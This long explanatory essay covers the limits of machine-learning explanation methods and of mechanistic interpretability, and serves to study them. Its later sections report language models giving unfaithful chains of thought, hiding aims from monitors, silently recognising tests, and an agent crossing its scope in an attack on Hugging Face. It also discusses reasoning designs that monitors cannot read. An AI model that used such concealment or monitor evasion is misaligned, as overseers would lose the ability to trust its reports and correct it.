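Credits also don't show how a model computes its answer. A program that adds 4 and 6 gets the same credits as one that looks up the answer in a stored list of four cases. Two networks that behave identically until someone trains them further, like those of Bakman and colleagues, would also get the same credits before that training. When a model makes a prediction about a disease, the credits explain the prediction rather than the disease itself.

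### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem is general, even if models B and C are artificial. Its theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does *integrated gradients*, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

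There are two further assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and some of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, while varying freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy the second assumption.

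Suppose someone uses the credits to decide between two claims about the model near the case, for example that a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score or that it would lower it. Consider the chance of a right answer when the first claim is true, and the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

chance if the first is true + chance if the second is true ≤ 1

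Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so in this sense the credits are no better than a coin.

A model with one feature, such as income, shows why. Completeness fixes the credit for income as f(x), the applicant's score, minus the average of f. If the score is 5 and the average is 3, the credit is 2 whether the score is rising or falling with income at that point, as long as the scores of people with very different incomes keep the average at 3.

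This result concerns the worst case, which ordinary training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the credits to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. In almost every experiment, predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing. LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, as did simple gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, though the features were single pixels, which people rarely ask about.

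Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival. The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the Shapley values.

The paper recommends changing the feature and running the model again. By its formula, if a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%, five runs have a 92% chance of revealing it, provided the output can't change faster than the input. A similar guarantee for ten features together takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Someone still has to know which features to test.

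### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the decision. People tend to judge these maps by eye, so if a network recognises a bird and the map highlights the bird, the map looks right to them.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced a network's answer, can be misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, until the network could no longer recognise anything. A map that explained the network should then have changed completely. Maps made from simple gradients did change, and so did those from GradCAM. But maps from *guided backpropagation*, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals on the way, hardly changed.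 With integrated gradients, a bird in the test image was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pixels marked as counting for or against the answer no longer matched those in the original map.

They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize which label went with which picture. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

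*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained more than one object and the networks had learned to label different ones, because it highlighted the object that determined the label. Some of the original failures may therefore have occurred because the pictures had only one thing worth highlighting.

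Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network, not that a person can learn from the map how the network decides. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not why those parts were evidence for a dog rather than a flute.

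### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, hoping the explanations will agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had come across conflicting explanations. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

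The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. In one dataset, which described defendants by seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. LIME and SHAP agreed well about which patches of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the single-pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers asked people how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses were that they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

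Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and measure the same quantity, which they usually don't. In model C, a method that removes the fever and measures the change in score would report that fever lowers the score by 1, while SHAP would give fever a credit of +4. Both results are correct because the methods measure different quantities, but a user who sees two charts labelled "importance" has no way to know that.

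Newer work has clarified the problem but not solved it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could be a real improvement if training makes the network closer to linear near each case, since most methods give correct results for a linear model. But agreement alone does not show that the explanations are right. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP and varied the model. It found that models of different kinds can make the same predictions while SHAP credits their inputs differently. Two lenders might then give an applicant the same decision for different reasons. This would not be an error in SHAP, because the models may really use different information.

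*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tests whether the credits carry useful information. It combines the credits from many cases into one curve per feature and uses the curves to make predictions. Curves from SHAP and LIME gave better predictions than curves made by averaging the model's outputs directly. So the credits carry some information about the model as a whole, even though they can mislead someone who wants to know what would change one decision.

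### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin has a more general objection to all these methods. She argues that if an explanation always agreed with the model, people could use it instead of the model, and if it sometimes disagrees, they can't rely on it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and she concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

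This argument fits best when the explanation is a second model meant to imitate the first. Even then, a user can often find where the two disagree by running both on the same case. Cases where they agree for different reasons are harder to notice. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin points out that COMPAS might depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The simple model could then have matched the scores closely and still given the wrong reason for them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

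An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, though. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire it represents, and later generations find it useless. A map helps because it leaves things out. Similarly, "This patient's score would fall from 10 to 6 without the fever" describes only a tiny part of model A, but it is exactly true. So the dilemma doesn't rule out a partial explanation that answers one question correctly.

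Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether partial explanations help in practice. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed its answers on ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its answers. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

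The experiment had no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs for longer, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. In another experiment, closer to real use, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism posts. Its accuracy on ordinary web pages about religion was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). People with no training in machine learning could generally choose the better classifier from the explanations, even though the worse one had scored higher on the held-out posts.

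A partial explanation can reveal that a model is using something it shouldn't if the fault is prominent, but it is much less useful for showing that the model has no such fault. An explanation that lists six words leaves out any others the model used, and an explanation of one case may miss a fault that appears only in others. LIME partly addresses this with a procedure that picks a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. In the pneumonia project, the procedure might well have picked an asthmatic patient. But if asthma had not appeared in any of the lists, the doctors could not have concluded that the network did not use it.

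### Reasons in a model's own words

Language models can state their reasons in sentences, so nobody has to choose a baseline or interpret a chart. The chain of thought that developers' monitors read is often persuasive, but that doesn't make it faithful to how the model reached its decision.

The usual test of faithfulness plants a reason that the researchers know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
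2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert chose option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases admit using the hint.

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 78 of them, the rate is 39%.

This was the rate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, in a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a different figure for the same study, less than 20% for reasoning models, perhaps because the rate varied between models and hints. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without this training.

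*Lie to Me* (March 2026) reported a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning mentioned the hint in 74.8% of the answers that a hint had changed, and never mentioned it in the remaining quarter. Several differences could explain the increase. The new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted vaguer acknowledgments, and the company may have updated the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that the result varies with where and how the hint reaches the model. A single percentage therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

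Hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes testing a model without them by asking it both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Some leading models have answered yes to both and given reasons each time, so at least one of those arguments must be a rationalisation. The paper also reports cases where the reasoning contained nothing false but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the action from it.

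A different problem arises when a model is supposed to follow a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) sorted models' reasoning by how the models departed from such sources. In 65.1% of the cases for a Claude Sonnet model, the reasoning argued that the source was misinformation before the model departed from it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, more often departed from the source with no sign of this in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful to the source 81.3% of the time. These figures measure whether a model did its task, so they are not comparable with the hint rates. Claude's stated reason may have been its real one, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would have seen a responsible concern about misinformation. The monitor would have needed the original instruction to notice that the model was disobeying.

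Developers can train models to do better on these measures, but according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), each training method targets one measure of faithfulness, and the gains may not carry over to others. A model that has learned to mention planted hints may still fail to mention influences that nobody planted.

### Computations too long to leave unwritten

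A more hopeful argument is based on how language models work. A transformer produces one token at a time, and the calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers. The results of later layers can reach earlier ones only through the tokens the model has already written. The model must therefore write intermediate results into the text when a computation has too many steps for one pass.

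*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a measure called *opaque serial depth*. It is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair.

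A network with one input, two layers of four ReLU units and one output has a depth of 9. The first layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which has a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, which increases the depth by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which increases it by another 3.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest of the four they measured and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The length of the text hardly matters. For the largest model, the limit is

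11,322 + 20 · log₂(number of tokens)

so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The design matters much more. Some researchers have proposed models that pass their internal activity from one step of reasoning to the next without turning it into words. If people could not read that activity, 1,000 such steps in the largest Gemma model would raise the limit to about 12 million. With a memory that the model can keep updating in an unreadable form, there would be no limit at all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid such designs.

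The measure also helps to explain the hint results. Copying an answer from a hint takes little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything about it. A long plan takes more, so the model is more likely to need to write it out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* put errors into the written reasoning and found that how much they affected what followed depended on the difficulty of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe other experiments in which models had trouble hiding their aims from a monitor on tasks that they could do only by reasoning in writing.

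The argument has limits, though. More than 11,000 steps may be enough for much unspoken reasoning, and the figures are upper limits on what a model could do, so they don't measure how much it does. The argument also requires someone to judge that the tokens are readable. Models learn to write from human text, which is a good reason to expect their words to have the usual meanings, but further training rewards reasoning for being useful, and enough of it could make the meanings drift. A model could in theory hide a code in ordinary-looking sentences. A text can also contain the necessary intermediate results without showing a reader which of them mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares how important people or models judge each step to be with how much the step affects the answer. It treats these as separate questions because a clear step may have no effect on the answer.

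Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that when a model's outputs are actions, explaining them afterward is too late. He wants models with several readable checkpoints inside each calculation, where a person could step in. For example, a person could check the amount of a refund before a customer-service system pays it. This is a fair criticism of LIME and SHAP, but it is weaker against a chain of thought, because a monitor can read the reasoning before the system acts on it. Yang replies that the monitor can only reject the result, without finding the part of the computation responsible, but rejecting a bad refund may be all a company needs. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built his kind of model with the breadth of a large language model.

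### What a stated reason can verify

A stated reason is most useful when it reveals a problem. When one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, investigators had strong evidence that it had recognised a limit and crossed it. A chain of thought without such a statement is much weaker evidence of good conduct, especially if the misconduct would have needed little computation.

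Suppose a language model recommends sending a pneumonia patient home and writes that she is young and her blood oxygen is normal. Her doctor can look up both facts and judge whether they justify the decision. This check doesn't depend on the stated reasons being the real ones. To test whether the model relies on these facts, the doctor can change the age or the oxygen reading and see whether the recommendation changes. But the record might contain a manager's note about a shortage of beds, and the note might have influenced the model without the model mentioning it. The doctor could test for that by deleting the note and asking again, but would first have to suspect that the note mattered.

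## Reading the mechanism inside a trained network

People who use LIME, SHAP or planted hints change a model's input and observe its output, without looking at the calculation in between. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out that calculation from the network's weights and internal activity. If researchers could do this completely, premise 4 would be false. A doctor could then find out that a model had used a note about a bed shortage without first suspecting the note.

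### Features, circuits and interventions

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its *activity*. Researchers first look for *features*, patterns in the activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas.

The simplest tool is a probe. To look for asthma in a medical network, someone could record the activity h for thousands of patients, half of them asthmatic, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

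w · h + b

is above 0 for the asthmatic patients and below 0 for the others. If this works on new patients, the activity contains the information. Researchers usually keep probes this simple because a more flexible one might work out the answer by itself. But somebody has to think of asthma first, and the pendulum experiments showed that a network may not use what a probe can read.

A sparse autoencoder finds features that nobody has named in advance. Researchers turned to it because single units are often hard to interpret. Many units respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them. This is known as *superposition*. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activity h as a much longer list of features a, nearly all of them 0, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. If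 ĥ is the rebuilt version, training in the simplest design makes this total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity, and the second is a penalty for using features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between them. Suppose one description uses 2 features and has an error of 0.5, while another uses 50 and has an error of 0.1, with every active feature at strength 1. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.52 and 0.60, so training favours the description with 2 features. If λ is 0.001, the totals are 0.502 and 0.15, so training favours the one with 50. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on λ. People or other models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

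A *circuit* is a set of units or features in the network, and the connections between them, that carries out some task. Researchers look for circuits by measuring how strongly each feature affects later ones, and test them by changing the activity while the network runs. They can set a feature to 0 (*ablation*) or give it the value it has for a different input (*patching*). If the rest of the network uses a feature as information that the state is Texas, replacing it with the one for California should change the answer predictably.

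### A network that adds on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took all these steps for a small one-layer transformer and recovered nearly the whole calculation. They trained the network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too.

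The method it had learned resembles adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours. To add 50 to 100, start at 100 and move the hand on by 50. It passes 0 and stops at 37, so there is no need for a separate division. The network's version works like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far the hand moves for each hour.
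2. Combine the two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

3. Compare the result with every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

This is 1 if c is the right answer and less if it isn't. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and chooses the c with the highest total.

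With only one value of k, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. When the scores for all five values are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Of the 512 units in the network's hidden layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single value of k. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of those units with the values from the formula, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, but keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns of hidden activity that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than random guessing. So the circuit was enough to do the task, and the rest of the network could not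 do it alone.

The explanation has little practical value for checking this network, because a computer can try all 12,769 pairs in moments. But it did reveal progress during training that the held-out test scores didn't reflect. The clock method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network discarded its memorised answers.

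The researchers caution that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures suit only small networks on one task.

### Tracing a language model's steps

In a language model, nobody can list all the inputs, and the same units take part in countless tasks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that Anthropic developed for explaining one output at a time:

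1. Train a large set of sparse features to stand in for the model's ordinary layers, leaving its attention units alone. The training objective is similar to the autoencoder's, except that the features must reproduce what the layers put out, and each feature can contribute to all later layers.
2. Run a prompt and record which features are active. Wherever their output differs from the original model's, add an error term to make up the difference.
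3. Hold the attention fixed, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an *attribution graph*.
4. Remove the weakest contributions, and group the remaining features by hand into steps with names.
5. Change the corresponding activity in the original model, and see whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with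 California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

Another experiment used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing them there changed the final word. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

The Dallas result is good evidence of an intermediate step, because the California swap is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the answer. But the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account is incomplete even for this short sentence.

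The method also explains only part of a model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues ran the sparse features of a small 18-layer model without error terms, and the result predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They had made the test harder by excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Adding the error terms makes the outputs always match, but these terms restore the missing part without explaining it. In one example graph, named features and input words supplied 80% of what went into the important parts, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to the prompt. Removing the weaker parts to make a graph readable also reduces coverage. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only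 a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Some of the missing part is in the attention units. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model picked the option marked as correct inside the network, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. This gap would be serious in the hospital example, where a graph might show that a word from the manager's note had influenced the recommendation without explaining why the model had attended to the note.

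### Newer ways to read a network's activity

Several methods from 2026 produce words directly, without anyone having to assemble a graph. In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing. The researchers read these with a *Jacobian lens*, which uses a table of average sensitivities to translate a layer's activity into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to this average. Their improved lens sorts the activity into clusters, makes a separate table for each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original lens.

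A *natural language autoencoder* produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of a language model and trained them together. One turns the activity h into a description, and the other has to recover the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making

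‖h − reconstruct(describe(h))‖²

small. If the description leaves out something important, the other copy has more trouble rebuilding the activity. But nothing in the objective requires the sentences to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, or add plausible details that make no difference to the reconstruction. In practice, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

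Other researchers are returning to single units, usually called *neurons*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons had something to do with the fact. If these results hold more widely, superposition may be less of an obstacle than researchers had thought.

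### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

All these methods assume that there is a definite mechanism to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that a computer could list nearly every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this from simpler operations, such as

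(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

XOR can be computed in at least two ways, only one of which involves working out whether both inputs are 1. A network with just two hidden layers of three units each contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. Another approach starts from an algorithm and looks for places in the network that match it. Both algorithms tested this way passed a strict intervention test perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total of locating them in the network.

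Larger networks had more interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because this left less unused capacity, so the problem may be less extreme in a language model. But a larger network for recognising handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

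One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, either explanation of a network works for predicting the behaviour that both cover. This is less reassuring for inputs outside the test, where two circuits that agree on XOR data may differ. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states.

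It is unclear how much this matters in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the inputs used to search for a circuit produced different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that these circuits did the same job and were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the method of analysis within limits an expert could defend, and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both results may be right, since one study varied the inputs and the other varied the method. The second is more troubling for anyone who wants to use a circuit as evidence in a safety report, because another competent analyst could have submitted a different one.

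*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined a popular kind of demonstration. The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. To find out how many neurons in such a group are necessary, Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three smaller models. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it is when the model answers only the first step, then did the same for all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

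| Model | Questions | Answer changed, all 12 neurons | Answer changed, 12 random neurons | Smallest group that worked | Two separate groups worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The chosen neurons clearly mattered, but the full group was almost never necessary. In more than half the cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed the pattern only after looking at some of the results.

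Another of his experiments gives a stronger warning. He set 12 chosen neurons to 0 in a model that was answering questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas setting random neurons to 0 had no effect. The result carried over to new questions. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they had for *other* capital cities, almost nothing happened, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to favour the right answer as strongly as it did, but they carried almost no information about which city was right. A researcher who had compared them only with random neurons might have concluded that they were a circuit for capital cities.

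### Readable features without a learned mechanism

A readable feature may also reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. A language model with random weights still gives each word its own code, so its activity differs between sentences that contain "Sally" and sentences that don't. A sparse autoencoder could pick out that difference, and a person reading the examples would confidently label it "Sally". Some saliency maps have the same problem.

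The same remedy applies, which is to repeat the analysis on a randomised network and see which features still appear. Interventions are a further safeguard, because a random network has no correct answer about Dallas for the Texas feature to change, so the swap to California could not succeed there. The objection therefore weakens the Dallas experiment much less than it weakens claims that rest on readable features alone, such as the share of features that an evaluator can label.

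### Finding one mechanism does not exclude another

Even a correctly identified circuit may not be the only one a network uses for a task. Networks can learn at least two solutions to modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the clock method and an unfamiliar but readable alternative called "Pizza", which researchers found in other networks trained on this kind of task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), a single network can contain several of these methods in parallel.

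In principle, researchers can test for a second mechanism by removing the one they have found and seeing whether the behaviour survives. When Nanda's team did this, their network's performance collapsed. This shows that researchers can sometimes rule out a second mechanism, at least for a task with a complete list of inputs. In a language model, a backup may operate only on prompts that nobody has tried. Suppose investigators find the circuit that makes a model refuse to hide its mistakes from its user. Another part of the model might still cause it to hide mistakes in long coding tasks, and studying the first circuit would not reveal this.

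### Circuits that a solver can check

One answer to these doubts is to turn the claim about a circuit into something a computer can prove. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a simple task, choosing whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A solver, which is a program of the same general kind as the network verifiers described earlier, checked four properties over a fixed list of prompts:

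1. The circuit always makes the same choice as a short, readable program.
2. Each connection in the circuit is necessary for at least one prompt.
3. Changes that should be irrelevant, such as different words inside the quotation, never affect the choice.
4. Small changes to the numbers in the final layer never affect the choice.

The fourth is the easiest to follow in detail. The model gives each mark a score, which is a weighted sum of the final activity. If the weights are u for the right mark and v for the wrong one, and each number in the activity changes by at most ε, the gap between the scores can shrink by at most

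ε · Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

The choice is therefore safe if the original gap is larger than this. Unlike a test, the calculation covers infinitely many possible changes.

Somani proved all four properties for circuits in a tiny model with about 8,000 parameters. In a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, he first tried to find an exact circuit by removing unneeded parts. The best small circuit gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, he got an exact match on new prompts only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads, so the circuit was hardly simpler than the model.

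He then changed the model to make a proof possible. He removed a mathematical operation that is awkward for solvers, replaced attention heads with short programs, and limited further training to the parts belonging to those programs. The resulting circuit had three connections, and a computer checked all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

The proof has considerable limits, which Somani lists in full. It applies to the altered model and does not show how the original one chose quotation marks. It covers only the choice between two marks on 1,280 listed prompts, and the solver found a prompt outside the list where the circuit goes wrong. Simply running the 1,280 prompts would also have been enough to compare the choices, so the proof adds most in the other properties.

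It does not exclude another mechanism either. When Somani switched off both attention heads he had selected in the unaltered model, it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98.1%), so the model already had a backup route. In earlier attempts, further training had made the whole model rely on such routes and bypass his programs, which is why he restricted the training. He concludes that "we must build the object we can verify". This is close to Rudin's advice to use readable models from the start, applied to one small part of a network.

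### Searching for an aim that somebody planted

Researchers can test their methods more directly by having one team train a model to pursue an unwanted aim but otherwise behave normally. Another team, which may consist of AI agents, then examines the model without knowing the aim and tries to identify it. Since the first team knows the aim, it can score the other team's findings, much as physicists could score a network against Newton's law.

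Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated version of this test. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that comparing each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons were less effective for some other tasks, such as recognising harmful text, where they did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

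Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge and then confirm that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap tested several such methods on cybersecurity knowledge. When they examined the neurons, most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, which ordinary tests could easily have missed.

These comparisons show which tools are better, but what a clean audit is worth depends on the rate at which auditors find aims that are really there. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of models like this one have a hidden aim, and that auditors find it 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim is

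(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

If the rate were 95%, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. So audits with a planted aim can produce the kind of number needed for safety decisions, provided that planted aims are about as hard to find as natural ones. They may be easier to find, because an aim added in a short burst of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually, and investigators in such a test usually know that there is something to find.

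### Internal evidence before and after release

Developers have begun to use these methods on models they intend to sell. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that Anthropic analysed a Claude model's internal activity during a safety audit in 2025. When the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, natural language autoencoders indicated that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The usual method, searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, would have missed this.

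Still, detecting recognition in the model's activity does not show that it changed the model's behavior. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the recognition inside the model and rerun the same tests. If they found no sign of recognition, the strength of that evidence would depend on how reliably the method had detected it before.

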